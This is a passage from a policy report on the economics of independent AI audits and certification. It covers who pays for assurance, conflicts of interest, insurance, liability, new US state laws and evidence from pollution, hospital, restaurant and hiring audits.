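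Buyers' interests can also bias assurance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards those clients' positions. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) adds that when sellers pay, buyers can learn something from the absence of a certificate. A certifier that sells inspections to buyers has a reason to keep the market opaque, since buyers who are unsure about quality need more inspections.

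### Harm to people who aren't the buyer

In all these models, the buyer suffers if the product is bad. Suppose instead that a safe credit model is worth 100 to a bank and costs 70 to supply. An unsafe one is worth 95 to the bank and costs 10, but does 75 worth of damage to people it wrongly refuses. Counting everyone, the safe model produces a net benefit of 30 and the unsafe one only 10. But the bank will pay only 5 more for the safe model, which costs 60 more to supply. It therefore buys the unsafe one, and would still do so if certificates were free and perfectly accurate.

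A court that buys a risk score is in a similar position, because if the score is too high, the defendant serves the extra months in jail. Insurance only partly solves this problem. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* notes that insurance mainly deals with legal liability and can't address every kind of AI risk. As with AIUC's policies, harm that nobody notices leads to no claim.

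### Remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the auditor | Shopping, and leniency in the hope of repeat business | Auditors can't win clients by doing better work |
| Companies pay into a common fund | An auditor's dependence on one client | Large contributors may influence the fund |
| Auditors are liable for bad reports | Carelessness and false certificates | Auditors may refuse risky clients or hedge every conclusion |
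| A regulator repeats some audits | Errors that buyers would never notice | It needs the same scarce experts and access |
| The law requires an audit | Harm to people who aren't the buyer | Suppliers look for the cheapest pass |
| The law gives audited companies or their auditors some protection from lawsuits (a safe harbour) | Fear that an audit will create legal trouble | Injured people may lose compensation |

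Someone still has to pay assigned auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the assessors of leading AI companies and rotate them after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Because an industry body would start the fund, the plan calls for an independent non-profit to run it, partly to avoid antitrust problems. Most suppliers of sepsis tools are far smaller and would need a different formula. Researchers have tried assigning auditors and paying them centrally for audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, but Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend one for frontier AI.

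They think insurers deserve attention as payers, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) casts doubt on this with a model of insurance for providers of human backup for AI. In the model, an underwriter acting alone buys no monitoring, however cheap it is. When the underwriter can't distinguish competent providers from the rest, it overcharges the competent ones and keeps the excess, so monitoring can't increase its profit. The paper instead proposes a documentation standard that would let the providers buy the monitoring themselves.

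If suppliers keep paying for audits, they could pay before the results are known. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the three main credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their initial work upfront. Bolton and colleagues show that this removes the reason to inflate a rating but doesn't stop sellers from shopping for the best one, so they would also require agencies to publish every rating that a seller has paid for. AI auditors could do the same by registering each audit before it starts. But an auditor who has already been paid may work less carefully, so somebody has to check the methods.

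Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but its expected cost can easily exceed the price of the audit. A 1% chance of $10 million in damages has an expected cost of $100,000, more than many hospitals would pay for an audit. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, find that when organisations must have a certificate whatever the price, making certifiers more liable can reduce outsiders' trust. In their model, holding the organisation that made the false statement liable works better, which is a reason to sue the supplier first.

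Repeat checks are the most direct answer to Strausz's problem, because they don't depend on customers noticing anything. If a regulator repeats one audit in ten and always detects a false certificate, the penalty must exceed $750,000 to deter a certifier from taking a $75,000 bribe. Losing its licence could cost the certifier that much. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees auditors of listed companies. The proposed body wouldn't have to repeat every test, but it would need access to the systems as well as the paperwork.

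Unlike voluntary certification, a mandate can take unsafe tools off the market. In the sepsis market with the 80% test, all 50 unsafe tools stay on sale when certification is voluntary, about 47 of them without a certificate. If the law banned uncertified tools, all 50 unsafe suppliers would apply but only 10 would pass. The certified price would fall to 86, and safe suppliers would barely break even. With the 50% test, the same law would drive out both safe and unsafe suppliers. A legislature should therefore know how accurate a test is before making it compulsory, and should pair the mandate with repeat checks, because suppliers gain more from cheating when a certificate is compulsory.

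Safe harbours are a gentler way to create demand. A supplier that expects $1 million in legal claims would pay $200,000 for an audit that protected it from them, even if the audit was worthless. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrower safe harbour for good-faith auditors and safety researchers, as long as they follow established practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. A safe harbour for suppliers would need at least as many conditions, and should lapse if the supplier misled the auditor, ignored a serious finding or sold a version that the auditor hadn't tested.

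## Who buys AI assurance today, and attempts to create demand

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that the AI assurance market in 2024 had 524 firms with about 12,500 employees. Together the firms generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly their sales minus what they bought from other businesses), or about £1.9 million per firm.

The count uses a broad definition that includes anyone selling goods or services for assessing AI, so AI developers and general consultancies appear alongside specialists. The government's first survey, in November 2024, classed only 84 of the 524 as specialised. The roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based" firms and does not explain the difference. The figure of 524 probably includes foreign companies that sell in Britain. By the government's account, independent assessors are a fairly small part of the market.

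Forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2024 the government projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later it projected £18.8 billion, from the same starting figure, if Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. The first forecast implies growth of about 18.5% a year and the second about 30%. The second is nearly three times as large mostly because it uses different assumptions, and neither shows strong demand for audits from hospitals or banks.

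### Who sells, and who pays

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the AI assurance industry through interviews with people who work in it. Some firms test systems technically, for example by trying to make them fail. Others recruit doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge whether a system would work in their field. Others sell software that companies use to run their own tests. Many firms combine these services. Accountancy and cybersecurity firms also sell certificates and reports on a company's controls.

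The customer is usually the company that built the system or a large company that wants to use it. Patients, borrowers and defendants hardly ever commission an audit. According to Fathom, a very large company looking for an evaluator typically calls one of a handful of well-known names. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she always has to help the client define what a good result would be.

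This makes it possible to test an unusual product, such as an AI agent that handles disputed insurance claims. It also means a hospital can't easily compare reports from two firms, and the supplier paying for the test helps to choose the criteria. Buying software instead of advice may not solve the problem. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

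The market for testing the most capable general-purpose models is smaller. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for developers of these models, describes the market as relatively new, with few outside organisations able to do the work. Koivula and Tlaie add that many of these assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

### Evidence that demand is weak

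Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts who had worked on audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training. They broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each, and about who should certify assessors. The interviewees expected regulation and commercial pressure to be the main forces making the industry more professional.

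Most of these people supply assurance or set the rules for it. They know which skills are scarce, but they are a less reliable source on why a hospital's purchasing committee decides not to buy it. They also have some reason to favour laws that would bring them customers.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, likewise concludes that demand for independent assurance is lower than its value warrants. It attributes existing demand to regulation, liability and market expectations, and expects demand to grow as assessors improve and buyers learn more about the risks. Assessors often can't get access to the systems and documents they need. This probably lowers demand, since an audit without proper access is of little use to a buyer.

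Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at a February 2026 workshop in Paris also blamed weak demand largely on a lack of visibility, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to fund a market that hadn't shown it could grow. Better advertising would help if buyers didn't know that assurance existed, but much less if they had worked out that most of the benefit goes to others.

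Four kinds of pressure could make buyers pay, and they don't all reach the same organisations:

| Pressure | Hospitals | Lenders | Courts | Developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Strong if hospitals buy together | Strong for large banks | Strong if one body buys for many courts | Large customers can ask for reports |
| Insurance | Possible through liability cover | Possible, mainly for lawsuits and errors | Weak | Weak for catastrophes, which have no loss record |
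| Liability | Real, but patients rarely trace harm to software | Weaker since the federal change on disparate impact | Weak, since judges are largely immune | Uncertain |
| Legal mandates | EU device rules from 2028 | Mostly supervision and self-assessment | Mostly self-assessment | Illinois audits from 2028 |

### Procurement

Buyers can create demand for assurance without a new law by refusing to buy untested products. No general law requires American software companies to get a SOC 2 report on their controls, but many get one because corporate customers ask for it.

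Suppose a supplier sells a sepsis tool to 400 hospitals for $50,000 a year each, and an independent test would cost $300,000. If three hospitals threaten to leave unless the supplier pays for the test, it risks $150,000 a year and may accept losing them. It will probably pay if thirty hospitals make the same threat, because it then risks $1.5 million a year. A hospital acting alone has little leverage, but American hospitals already buy many supplies through purchasing groups, which could add a clause to every contract requiring the supplier to pay for an independent test. A state's court administration could do the same for all its courts.

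Groves and colleagues want policymakers to encourage organisations that deploy AI to rely on assurance, partly because procurement can spread the practice. Partnership on AI thinks pressure from buyers could also lead suppliers to give assessors more access, but doubts this will always be enough.

If a hospital's contract requires only "a certificate", the supplier has a reason to look for the cheapest one. A contract that requires evidence for a testable claim, and gives the hospital the right to see the raw counts, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

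### Insurance

Insurers could encourage customers to buy assurance by charging less to cover tested systems or refusing to cover untested ones. Some have begun by limiting their own exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion may prompt a hospital to ask questions about its AI drafting assistant, but an insurer that has excluded the risk no longer has a financial reason to want the assistant tested.

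Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers. Both assess a system before insuring it. AIUC also links its insurance to testing, through its AIUC-1 standard.

This kind of cover is easier to price than the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose an insurer promises to pay a hospital $500,000 if its sepsis tool catches fewer than 160 of the next 200 cases. The odds are the same as for the hospital's drift alarm, so the expected cost is about $10,000 if the tool's true sensitivity is 85% and about $470,000 if it is 75%. To price the cover, the insurer needs a good test of the tool beforehand and some way of knowing that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't need a history of claims.

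The insurer has much less data on lawsuits. If it covers 300 hospitals for a year and receives no claims, the true claim rate could still be up to 1% a year by the rule of three. At an average of $2 million per claim, the expected cost could be between almost nothing and $20,000 per hospital a year. An audit could help the insurer rank the hospitals by risk, but it can't show how often injured patients will sue.

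Shared models make this worse. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer can expect around ten claims a year. If they all use one model and a single fault would affect every hospital, the insurer might see no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The long-run average could be the same, but the insurer would need far more capital.

The problem is greatest for catastrophes caused by the most capable models. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging such risks. It says a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would provide one by making independent verification a field of its own. Partnership on AI is more cautious. It expects insurance to increase the use of assurance eventually, but calls insurance "not a ready-made lever" because insurers first need better assessors and standards.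 The insurance and assurance industries may therefore have to develop together.

### Liability

A supplier that expects to be sued has a reason to collect evidence that it was careful, but the same evidence can help the person suing. If an audit finds that a sepsis tool misses half the cases in cancer patients, and the hospital keeps using it for them, the report could be very damaging in court. Cooley (2026), a law firm, warns AI developers that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. Liability therefore encourages audits mainly among organisations prepared to fix what the auditor finds, while others may prefer not to know about the problems.

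California considered a stronger incentive. Under the first version of its bill SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law instead makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This seems a sensible compromise, because a jury can weigh an audit by how thorough it was, whereas the original presumption would have made even a poor certificate valuable.

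The rule covers both users and developers of AI, so a Californian hospital or lender could benefit. Courts would gain little from it because American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings.

Assessors face legal risks of their own. Fathom reports that it is largely unsettled who pays when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, and that this discourages firms from entering the market. Brown wants specialised insurance for assessors. Without it, a small firm might reasonably refuse to audit a sepsis tool for $50,000.

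### Legal mandates

Europe's device rules will require a notified body to assess most sepsis tools from August 2028, while banks and suppliers to courts assess their own systems. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law goes further and requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before use and after significant changes. The most demanding new American mandate doesn't apply to ordinary AI tools in healthcare, justice or finance.

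In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits start in January 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is about catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and a credit model that wrongly refused thousands of borrowers one at a time wouldn't count as one.

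Each covered developer must hire and pay its own auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience employing experts in frontier model safety. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

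The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main requirements, one of which is to write and follow a safety framework. The developer chooses the thresholds in that framework, so a company with lenient thresholds could still get a clean report. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards exist for checking a company's controls, but Brown says there are no firm standards for what counts as sufficient testing of an AI system.

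Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, and each later one at most $3 million. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fines, if the redactions leave enough for the public to understand what went wrong.

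### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor that a government licenses or recognises to check AI systems against public goals. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would measure their results and take away the licences of those that fell short.

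This plan depends on companies being unable to opt out and on lenient regulators eventually losing their licences. Current American versions mostly make participation voluntary. Fathom's workshop report instead lists incentives for developers to take part: an advantage over competitors, legal certainty and protection from lawsuits, and access to insurance.

Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, has promoted this model in several states. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write rules for recognising IVOs and for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and the state doesn't endorse the systems IVOs check. The first draft of the bill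 offered developers more than the final version, which gives them very little beyond a better reputation and some evidence to use in court.

A companion law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), may matter more to hospitals and lenders. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. This applies to any kind of AI system, not just the most capable models. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, and their reports must state what they didn't examine and any important gaps in their access. Such a statement would have made the limits of the six-day investigation at OpenAI clear to readers.

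The register will show who an auditor is and which standards it follows. Auditors don't have to pass a competence test to register, and the state must say prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor could still hope to be hired by the client soon afterwards.

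The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) also reported an official estimate that running the register under an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Large accountancy firms could easily afford this, but some specialists couldn't.

Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia ordered a study of how to license IVOs, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026. In July a member of the New York State Assembly (2026) proposed outside verification of frontier developers. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) predicts that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit",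 though most of the new duties begin after 2027.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law in June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares it with proposals from two AI companies:

| | Congressional draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses or approves the assessor | A federal centre, CAISI, licenses assessors | Standards and licensing for assessors, with pooled funding | The developer retains its own auditor |
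| What CAISI sets | The safety outcomes | The safety outcomes | The audit method only |
| What happens if a model looks dangerous | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop it | The government can block or deter its release | The government advises |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need enough experts to judge the assessors. The think tank Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for assessing models systematically. Licensing a few assessors is cheaper than testing every model, but CAISI would still have to repeat some tests to check the assessors' work.

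Fathom expects competition between IVOs to produce a "race to the top". The economics of certification suggest that they could equally compete to be lenient, because the developer chooses which one to hire. California's ban on fees that depend on results is useful, but an IVO that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Neither California's laws nor Illinois's audit rules require a developer to disclose that it dropped an auditor partway through an audit. Anthropic's proposal is meant to include safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, and pooled funding could be one if the fund also chose the evaluator.

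Fathom favours compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for harm to individual people and property. Under that plan, verification would be voluntary for a hospital's sepsis tool, a bank's credit model and a court's risk score, although the person harmed by such a product usually isn't the one who chose it.

Verification also has to be technically possible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remains very difficult. A law that requires assessments before reliable methods exist may lead assessors to report confident conclusions based on little evidence. The risk is lower for sepsis alerts and credit scores, whose predictions assessors can compare with what happened.

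### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

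The companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safeguards work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise either by hiring a team with deep access for a year or by paying the consultants who designed its controls to review them for a week.

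Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is still fair. Illinois's law at least bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result, and the accord could easily have copied those rules.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. If it does, the missing definitions will matter much more, because companies will want to know the minimum they must do to comply. The accord covers the companies' own safeguards for frontier AI and does not require hospitals, lenders or courts to test the AI they buy.

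### Britain's roadmap

The British government has concentrated on improving the supply of assurance, starting with a profession of assessors. It was wary of certifying their methods, partly because of experience in cybersecurity, where certifying a product under an international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms gave up because of the cost.

The roadmap instead promised four things in September 2025:

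- a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and lay the ground for an AI assurance profession
- a framework of the skills that assessors need
- a map of the information that different kinds of assurance require, leading to guidelines on what clients should share
- an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

The mapping exercise could help a hospital most directly. If official guidelines listed the test data, version history and alert logs as normally necessary for auditing a sepsis tool, a supplier would find it harder to call a request for them unreasonable. But these would only be guidelines, and the government has promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into practice. The fund is for risks from highly capable AI, so much of the money may go to methods that hospitals and lenders don't need.

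UKAS has since accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, which advances one piece of the groundwork. The roadmap expressly excluded product certification.

None of the four promises requires anyone to buy an audit. More skilled assessors with better access should make assurance worth more to a buyer, and some demand may follow. The government could test this more quickly by using its own purchasing power. The National Health Service and the courts are among the largest potential customers for decision support in Britain, and they could require a local test with published counts in every new contract.

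## Whether audits and certificates reduce harm

Spending more on assurance is worthwhile only if it makes people safer. Claims that assurance works can refer to any of four outcomes, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the next.

| Outcome | For a sepsis tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates issued | More suppliers have a certificate | Whether they changed anything to get it |
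| Compliance | Suppliers and hospitals follow the standard | Whether the standard's rules improve the tool |
| Measured performance | The tool catches more cases in a test | Whether staff act on the alerts in time |
| Harm | Fewer patients die or suffer lasting injury | Whether the same money would have saved more people elsewhere |

To show that audits reduce harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. The most convincing way is to choose at random which organisations get audited, then compare deaths, injuries or losses in the two groups. The counts shouldn't come from the auditors, because a stricter auditor reports more faults even if the organisation is getting safer.

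### Checks that companies can't steer

The best experiment on auditing tested pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

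The audit system had safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, which gave auditors a reason to be lenient. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. When other engineers measured the same emissions, they found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

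The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which made four changes at once:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
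- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

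The plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If readings follow a bell curve, that would move a middling plant from 50th to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. About 70% of plants filed their audit reports under each system, so a study of filing rates alone would have missed the whole effect.

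Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four changes. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a randomly assigned auditor could still accept a side payment or skip the measurements if nothing else changed, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if repeat checks were the only change. Illinois's audit law for frontier AI bans fees that depend on the result but lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, so the Gujarat experiment offers little support for it.

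The experiment also didn't count illnesses, although pollution is known to damage health. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. If nobody penalises an AI supplier for a bad report, more honest audits may not lead to better products.

Research on workplace safety inspections has measured injuries directly. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that government inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries runs from about 2% to 18%, so the benefit could be fairly small. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

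A US Department of Labor review rates this evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list inspectors had used to select workplaces, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces to visit. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries. But these were government inspectors enforcing the law, so the result is weaker evidence about private certificates.

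Surprise visits seem to affect hospitals too. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (2018), a summary by AHRQ, the American federal agency for healthcare research, describes a study of 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission visited between 2008 and 2012. Patients admitted during the visits were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. Because the study compared each hospital with itself, differences in wealth or location can't explain the result. Staff may be more careful while inspectors are present. If so, the benefit fades soon after the visit, even though the accreditation lasts for years.

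### Comparing the certified with the uncertified

Most research on certification compares organisations that have a certificate with those that don't. One such study covered 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 American hospitals. Private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063.

Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, after adjustment for how ill they were. The gap didn't meet the preset threshold for statistical significance. For six common types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on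 deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its private competitors.

Both groups had outside checks, so this comparison shows at most that private accreditation adds little to a state inspection, not that outside checks are useless. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a gap of 0.4 percentage points would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it.

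The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to affect patient safety in hospitals much. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 1,043 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission or Det Norske Veritas. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, is more favourable. Of the 24 studies it found that looked at patients' clinical outcomes, 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. But several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that didn't. Well-run hospitals are likely to have both complete paperwork and fewer deaths, even if the paperwork does nothing for patients.

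With online privacy seals, the bias can be in the opposite direction, because operators of bad sites want a seal more than operators of good ones do. Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy than the rest, even when he looked only at complex commercial sites. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better.

TRUSTe responded that every successful applicant had to change something. That could be true without contradicting Edelman. Suppose 8% of applicants were untrustworthy and the required changes reduced this to 5.4%. The seal would have made those sites safer, but they would still be worse than the sites that never applied, of which 2.5% were untrustworthy. Edelman's comparison is the one a visitor needs when deciding whether to trust a site, but it doesn't measure how much the seal changed the applicants, which a government would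 need to know when deciding whether to subsidise it.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI. If large, wealthy hospitals are the first to get the Joint Commission's certificate for managing AI, their patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the certificate.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Comparing the same place before and after a new rule avoids some of this bias, but other things may change at the same time. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

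The last finding was very influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, count nearly 30 places around the world that adopted grades after that finding was published. In 61% of the adoption debates they found, somebody cited the fall in illness.

They could reproduce the original result but concluded that grading probably hadn't caused it. The original data covered only 1995 to 1999. When they extended the hospital records to 1983–2009, they saw that a salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, peaking in 1994. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling from an unusually high level. They also found nearly the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

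Ho and colleagues also found a problem in the statistical model, which relied on the assumption that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped that assumption, the effect disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced fall relative to central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, showed that adding two earlier years of data removed the evidence of an effect. The critics have the better case because neighbouring counties that shared the outbreak are the natural comparison.

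Nobody has overturned the findings that restaurants' inspection scores rose and customers paid attention to the grades. Grades may well have made restaurants cleaner, but the claim that they kept people out of hospital no longer has good support. Many AI assurance schemes could likewise improve test scores without measurably changing what happens to patients or borrowers.

### A certificate for the wrong silicone

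Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in Europe and elsewhere with a CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system and examined its design file. But from 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in the file.

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and didn't test the implants themselves. Before the auditors came, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the papers that mentioned it. The fraud lasted until 2010, when an unusual number of ruptures alerted French government inspectors, who found the silicone at the factory. By then roughly 300,000 or more women had the implants, and many later had them removed.

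A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. EU device law now requires them to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI supplier could commit a similar fraud more easily, by giving the notified body one model and hospitals another. An assessor could catch this by visiting a hospital unannounced and comparing the running model's fingerprint with the certified model's.

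### New York's hiring audits

The most closely studied compulsory AI audit is the one required by New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law does not ban tools that do badly in the audit, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid biased employers, which would lead employers to choose fairer tools.

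For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from only 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh more heavily than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, so two employers could use identical software and reach different answers. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that doesn't need an audit.

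Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single violation, but an audit that reveals a large racial gap could lead to a more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, and had found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They could find a follow-up from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

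Many of the audits revealed little about bias in practice. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers could also rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same tool, even if little or none of it came from their own hiring.

Missing information was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race and all of them were Black, the true ratio could be from 0.60, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all.

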